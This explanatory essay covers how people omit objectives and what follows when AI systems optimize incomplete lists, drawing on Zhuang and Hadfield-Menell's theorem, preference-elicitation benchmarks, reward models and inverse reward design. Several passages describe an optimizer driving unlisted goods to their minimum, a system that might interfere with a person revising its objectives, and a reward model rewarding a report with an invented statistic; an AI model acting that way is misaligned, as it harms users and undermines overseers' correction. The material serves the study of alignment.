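Researchers could easily test whether prompting suggests wants by varying the master list. They could show half the students "is at a large, established company" and the other half "is at a small company where I would know everyone". If 60% of each half ticked the item they saw, the two figures would add up to 120%. Hardly anyone can want both, so some students must have ticked an item only because it was there.

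Researchers could also test whether recognized objectives predict later choices, but the results would be hard to interpret. A student might tick "near family or friends" and then take an internship close to home because the list suggested it. Weber and Johnson describe studies in which asking students whether they would vote made them more likely to do so, and a single question about buying a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months.

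Comparing these students with others who never saw the list wouldn't show whether the list reminded them of objectives they already had or suggested new ones, because people who have forgotten an objective won't act on it, and neither will people who never had it.

Regret is a better test, because people should still be unhappy when a want they had forgotten goes unmet. Researchers could randomly assign students to tick the master list either before choosing an internship or only at the end of the summer. All the students would rate their satisfaction at the end of the summer, before anyone mentioned objectives. The researchers would use facts such as pay and distance from home to measure how each internship fell short, since an unhappy intern may complain about everything.

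Among students who saw the list first, the researchers would compare shortfalls on objectives the students had written, recognized, or left unticked. If the recognized objectives were real wants, falling short on them should lower satisfaction about as much as falling short on equally important written ones. If they were only passing suggestions, falling short on them should matter no more than falling short on the unticked ones.

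A comparison with the students who saw the list only at the end would show whether ticking an objective had itself caused the disappointment. If living far from family lowered satisfaction equally in both groups, the list would not be the cause.

Even this test couldn't show whether a student had remembered an objective or worked it out while reading the list. But if the objectives students ticked in the spring predicted which shortfalls bothered them in August, then either way the list would have helped them identify something that mattered to them.

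## Using stated objectives to direct an AI system

A job seeker who forgot to list "short commute" as an objective may still remember it on the way home from the interview and consider it before signing a contract. An AI system acting on the same list may get no such reminder, because it has only the objectives someone gave it and whatever it can infer.

A system may also create alternatives instead of choosing among existing ones. If salary and commuting time are unrelated across the jobs on offer, the best-paid job will on average have an ordinary commute. A system that designs the job to maximize salary will lengthen the commute whenever that allows a higher salary. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people drafting contracts, who also have to translate their goals into terms others can carry out.

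### What happens to things left off the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimizing an incomplete objective must leave a person worse off. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase indefinitely, and each has a minimum level. The person gives the system an objective that mentions only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world step by step until its score on that objective is as high as possible.

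If the system settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could still raise its score by lowering an unlisted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a listed one.

Ending at the minimum may be tolerable if the minimum isn't very low, so the main theorem concerns attributes that can fall a long way. For any level of value, however bad, optimization will eventually push the person to that level or below if even one unlisted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective if, and only if, the person's values and the limits on resources meet a mathematical condition called compactness. Loosely, it means that pushing the world ever further in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually produce this condition, because each extra unit of an attribute adds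 less value for the resources it uses.

### Four goods and a budget of 12

Suppose a person values four goods, and the true value of having amounts x₁ to x₄ is:

V = ln(x₁) + ln(x₂) + ln(x₃) + ln(x₄)

The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. The amounts can't add up to more than 12, and no good can fall below 0.1. The person starts with 2 units of each good, which leaves 4 units unused, and lists only the first two goods. The table shows what happens if the system uses the unused units first and then takes from the unlisted goods.

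| Situation | Goods 1 and 2 (listed) | Goods 3 and 4 (unlisted) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 each | 2 each | 2.77 |
| Spare budget used up | 4 each | 2 each | 4.16 |
| Gains wiped out | 5.24 each | 0.76 each | 2.77 |
| Optimization complete | 5.9 each | 0.1 each | −1.06 |
| Best possible split | 3 each | 3 each | 4.39 |

The system's own score rises throughout. The person also gains at first, so someone who checked only early on would conclude that the list was working. After that, raising every listed good from 4 to 5.9 adds a total of 0.78 to the true value, while cutting every unlisted good from 2 to 0.1 removes 5.99.

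Forgetting one good instead of two also causes a loss. The system would give the three listed goods 3.97 each and leave the fourth at 0.1, for a true value of 1.83.

A person might instead use the two-item list only to choose among three ready-made bundles: 3 of everything; 4, 4, 2 and 2; or 5, 4, 1.5 and 1.5. The last bundle ranks highest on the two listed items and is worth 3.81. That is 0.58 below the best bundle but still well above the starting point, because none of the bundles was extreme.

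### When the result fails

The example depends on diminishing returns. If true value were the total amount of the four goods, every way of spending the full budget would be worth 12, so the system's final split would be as good as an even one and better than the starting total of 8.

Whether the person gains or loses from an incomplete list also depends on how far the unlisted goods can fall. With a minimum of 1 instead of 0.1, the system would finish with 5 of each listed good and 1 of each unlisted one. The true value would be 3.22, so the person would gain. The person would break even at a minimum of about 0.76. Laws and contracts can set such minimums, for example by limiting working hours.

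Another assumption of the model is that listed and unlisted attributes compete for resources, but sometimes they support each other. For example, a shop that maximizes sales over many years can't let its service collapse, even if nobody listed good service as an objective.

The theorem describes the state a system eventually reaches, and a system that stops early may do only good. An assistant that picks one pair of shoes from a catalog has little opportunity to use up resources that the user's unlisted objectives depend on. The theorem gives more reason for concern about systems that control many resources for a long time.

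Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they list only the first two. As the system optimizes those two, true value rises and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair. The loss is limited in this example because the resource limit applies to the sum of the squared attributes, so pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The system would stop with the unlisted attributes at zero and a total value of 14.1, compared with a maximum of 20.

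### Holding things fixed and revising the list

One remedy is to make the system leave every unlisted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the listed attributes is a real gain. In the four-goods example, the system would stop at 4, 4, 2 and 2, for a value of 4.16. But it is hard for a system to avoid changing unlisted attributes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain so.

Another remedy is to let the person revise the list as the system works. This fails if the system is wasteful, because it might destroy a lot of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain on a listed one. The person could then stay safe only by switching it off immediately. The researchers therefore assume that the system takes from unlisted attributes only what it needs. Under that assumption, the person should list whatever currently adds the most value per unit of resources, and change the list when that changes.

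In the example, once goods 1 and 2 reach 4 each, the person would list goods 3 and 4 instead. The system would move some of the budget back, and the person would stop it when all four goods reached 3. If the person looked away for too long, goods 1 and 2 would fall to 0.1 too. The method therefore works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with the person's revisions to the list.

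Combining the remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, the person lists the attributes that currently add the most and the least value per unit of resources, and the system trades one for the other while keeping everything else fixed. This leads to the best possible state, but only if the assumptions behind both hold.

The person in this model knows everything they care about but can tell the system only some of it. By contrast, people who leave out about half of their relevant objectives can't add the missing ones until they think of them. Seeing something disappear may remind them that it mattered, but by then they have lost some of it.

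### Getting the system to ask

A system could reduce omissions by asking about preferences that bear on a task but that the user hasn't mentioned. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested how well four small language models do this. In the main task, GPT-4o played a user with a question and one to three hidden preferences, such as avoiding spicy food. The model under test could ask one question per turn, for up to ten turns. It drafted an answer after each turn, and the conversation counted as a success as soon as GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that a draft satisfied every hidden preference.

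The table averages the success rates of the four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Topic | One hidden preference | Three hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% | 91% |
| Personal finance | 83% | 81% |
| Pet ownership | 86% | 69% |
| Restaurants for travelers | 83% | 39% |
| Shopping | 62% | 32% |

Some models did much worse than these averages. Qwen2.5 succeeded in only 17% of the shopping conversations with three preferences. When a user asked about restaurants in Mumbai, it spent four turns on cuisines, regions, dishes and festivals before it asked about dietary restrictions and learned that the user avoided spicy food. People make a similar mistake when they list objectives from one category and never reach the next.

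A successful conversation doesn't always mean that the model discovered the hidden preferences. Mistral's successful conversations about medical care averaged about 1.7 questions, even though there were three preferences to discover. Either some answers revealed several preferences at once, or a sensible general reply satisfied preferences the model hadn't discovered. The judging was also imperfect, since GPT-4o followed its instructions fully in only 74% of the conversations that Tsaknakis and colleagues checked.

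*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct measure, the number of preferences that models elicited. Annotators wrote a complete specification for each of 101 website descriptions, then removed details to create short requests like those a client might make. This produced 632 hidden requirements about how users interact with the site, what content it contains, and its visual style. Each model could ask a simulated client up to 20 questions, one at a time. The client revealed a requirement only in reply to a relevant question.

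| Model | All requirements | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 20% | 19% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 12% | 16% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% |

When the models reasoned step by step before each question, they asked useful questions earlier, but most didn't elicit much more in total. DeepSeek stopped after about six questions instead of 11, and the total it elicited fell from 32% to 19%.

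The figures for style are surprisingly low, because one question about colors or layout should reveal something, and it would be odd if seven models almost never asked one. The scoring may be partly responsible. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about how many questions the models asked. GPT-5.2's average of 20 per website implies about 2,000 in total, but the breakdown by question type adds up to 437. The results are good evidence that models miss many requirements, but the exact percentages and the ranking are less reliable.

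*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* has the advantage of using real people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred 104 unstated requirements from the interviews at eSentire. One expert thought 73% of them would save time and the other thought 77% would, though they agreed only moderately about which ones. Nobody counted the needs the model missed, so these figures can't be compared with DeepSeek's 32%.

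The model also sometimes credited people with wishes they hadn't expressed. At its most accurate setting, about six of the 22 requirements it listed as explicitly stated were not. Most of these mistakes occurred when people described work they did by hand and the model took this as a request to automate it.

### Users who don't have an answer yet

The simulated users in the first two tests had fixed hidden lists, so they could always answer a relevant question. Real people may have forgotten a preference or not yet formed one. Jin and colleagues compared their simulated client with real people in 33 interviews and found substantial agreement about when to reveal a requirement. But this is little evidence of whether real clients have a complete list to reveal.

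In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) built simulated shoppers who start out unaware of most of their preferences. A shopper can state some preferences, such as price, when asked. They can state others only after seeing examples, and the rest only after an explanation, such as how two fabrics differ.

The researchers checked this idea with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. Nobody could answer all ten questions about its features without help. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Any written preference counted, so some may have been guesses people made because they had been asked twice.

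In the full test, a model talked to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommended five items. The shopper then chose one, using only the preferences they had become aware of. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but when it had to draw them out in conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models exceeded 56% for clothing, films or books. Many failures occurred because the shopper had learned too little about their own preferences to recognize the right item, even when it was among the five.

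*ACCORD* (2026) adds preferences that change during the conversation. A runner shopping for shoes might give up on a color that is out of stock, or decide they want carbon-fiber plates after the assistant mentions them. Asking "what do you want?" can't elicit a preference the runner forms only after hearing about an option. The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Prompting the models to consider what they didn't know about the user made no meaningful difference.

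Even in these newer tests, the researchers decided in advance what each simulated user would end up wanting. The tests can measure whether a model helps a user reach that preference, but not whether it has talked someone into a preference they will later regret. That would require evidence from real people. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) is a step toward this, since it trained models to help users form their goals and found that the improvements held up with real users.

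### When a question is worth its cost

A system could ask about everything, but most people would soon stop answering. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, modeled the trade-off. Each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each preference has a probability *p* of differing from the group's. The system asks about *k* preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses *B* of them wrong, the user's benefit is:

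U = n − k − B

Answering a question burdens the user as much as a wrong guess does, so there is no net benefit in asking just to learn a single preference. A question is worthwhile only if the answer also helps the system guess other preferences.

Suppose there are ten preferences, the groups are the same size and *p* is 10%. With no questions, the system guesses half of the preferences correctly, for an expected benefit of 5. After one question, the system can infer which group the user probably belongs to and guess 82% of the other nine correctly, which raises the expected benefit to 7.38. A second question lowers the benefit to 6.56 because the extra information isn't worth the effort. One question is better than none as long as *p* is below one third.

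A policy that works best on average can serve people with unusual tastes very badly. If 90% of users belong to one group, the system does best on average by asking nothing and assuming that everyone is in the majority, for an expected benefit of 8.2. A typical member of the majority then gets 9, while a typical member of the minority gets 1.

Park and colleagues also tested different policies on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average benefit. When they gave much more weight to the worst-off users, the best number of questions rose to nine or ten. In their theoretical model, though, giving more weight to the worst-off sometimes lowered the best number.

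The model helps explain omissions that have nothing to do with memory. Someone who asks for a picture of a robot under a tree may have a slight preference about the tree and decide it isn't worth typing. But the model assumes that users know their answers, that the system knows every preference it could ask about, and that all wrong guesses are equally harmful. In the four-goods example, the last cuts to an unlisted good do far more harm than the first, so a question that prevents those last cuts is much more useful than one about the shape of a tree.

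### Comparing outputs instead of listing objectives

Developers often train language models without asking anyone for a list. People look at two outputs and choose the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers output A to output B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)]))

If the value V is a weighted sum like the one for the two jobs, an objective on which both outputs score the same does not affect V(A) − V(B). The person's choice therefore gives no information about how much they care about that objective.

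In the four-goods example, a choice between bundles of 4, 4, 2, 2 and 5, 3, 2, 2 doesn't show whether goods 3 and 4 matter to the person, because both bundles contain the same amounts of them. A choice between 4, 4, 2, 2 and 3, 3, 3, 3 can show that they matter, but only if the person looks at those goods. Similarly, if one of two reports contains an invented statistic and the judge doesn't check it, the judge may choose the better-written report, and the reward model will then learn about style but not accuracy.

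Comparisons help with preferences that people recognize only when they see an example. In a further test by Tsaknakis and colleagues, simulated users could comment on draft summaries instead of only answering questions. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64–80%, depending on the type of text, to 98–100%. These users already knew their three preferences, so the test shows that reacting to a draft is an efficient way to communicate preferences, but it doesn't show that drafts remind people of forgotten ones. Comparisons are less useful when someone needs an explanation first, such as a shopper who doesn't know that one of two similar sweaters will shrink in the wash.

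A reward model can also learn objectives that nobody listed. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a method for finding them. The method compares outputs from successive stages of training and finds cases where the objectives identified so far poorly explain the reward. A language model then proposes an objective that could explain those cases, and other models check that it is understandable and changes predictably during training. The resulting short lists of objectives accounted for more than 90% of the behavior of popular open-source reward models. In one case, the method revealed that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts.

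Developers can read such a list and reject objectives they don't want. But the method describes only what the reward contains, so the list will omit any objective that never influenced the reward. To find a missing objective, developers still need outputs that differ on it and a judge who notices the difference.

### Treating the list as evidence

Another approach is to assume that the list will be incomplete and change how the system interprets it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a designer's written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it.

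In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on maps of dirt and grass, and doesn't think about lava. A robot that follows her reward literally may drive straight through lava if that is the shortest route. The alternative is for the robot to consider which true rewards could have led Alice to write what she did:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behavior on the training maps)

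In the formula, Alice is more likely to write a reward if it produces behavior she values on the maps she had in mind, and β measures how good she is at writing such a reward. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backward from the stated reward to the possible true ones. The training maps had no lava, so a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behavior there, and the robot can't tell which one Alice wants.

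The robot also needs a cautious way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose that crossing lava saves 2 points of travel time and that, as far as the robot can tell, lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. A robot that maximizes the average result would cross, because the average is +2, but one that plans for the worst case would go around to avoid a possible −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning, and their simulated robot entered lava much less often than one that obeyed its stated objective literally. Worst-case planning helped even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The benefit was smaller when software first sorted the terrain into known types, because the software could mistake lava for the target.

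The cautious robot would avoid the unfamiliar terrain even if it were a pot of gold. The result also depends on what the robot compares the worst case with. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several options, including judging each state separately or measuring rewards against a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, which brings back the burden of asking.

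The method also can't recover every kind of omission, because the true reward has to be among those the robot considers, or close to one of them. The researchers tested only simple rewards that add up weighted features, and they assumed that designers make random errors rather than systematic ones.

That last assumption matters for people who forget their own objectives. Alice left out lava because it never came up, but the job seeker left out commuting even though the jobs being considered differed on it. Inverse reward design would treat this omission as evidence that commuting doesn't matter, because it assumes a competent designer would have included it.

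In the first student study, omitting an objective seemed to be only weak evidence that it didn't matter. Students ticked about half of the master list overall, and about 35% of the 22 or so items they had not written down themselves. The 35% figure may be too high if the list suggested some of those objectives. A system could use a rate like this to decide which omissions to ask about, giving priority to those that would do the most harm if the objective did matter.

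*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. This is reasonable for Alice, who would object to lava as soon as anyone mentioned it, but less so for someone who works out what they want only while looking at the options. That person doesn't yet have a complete reward for the system to infer, so the system has to allow for preferences they haven't formed.
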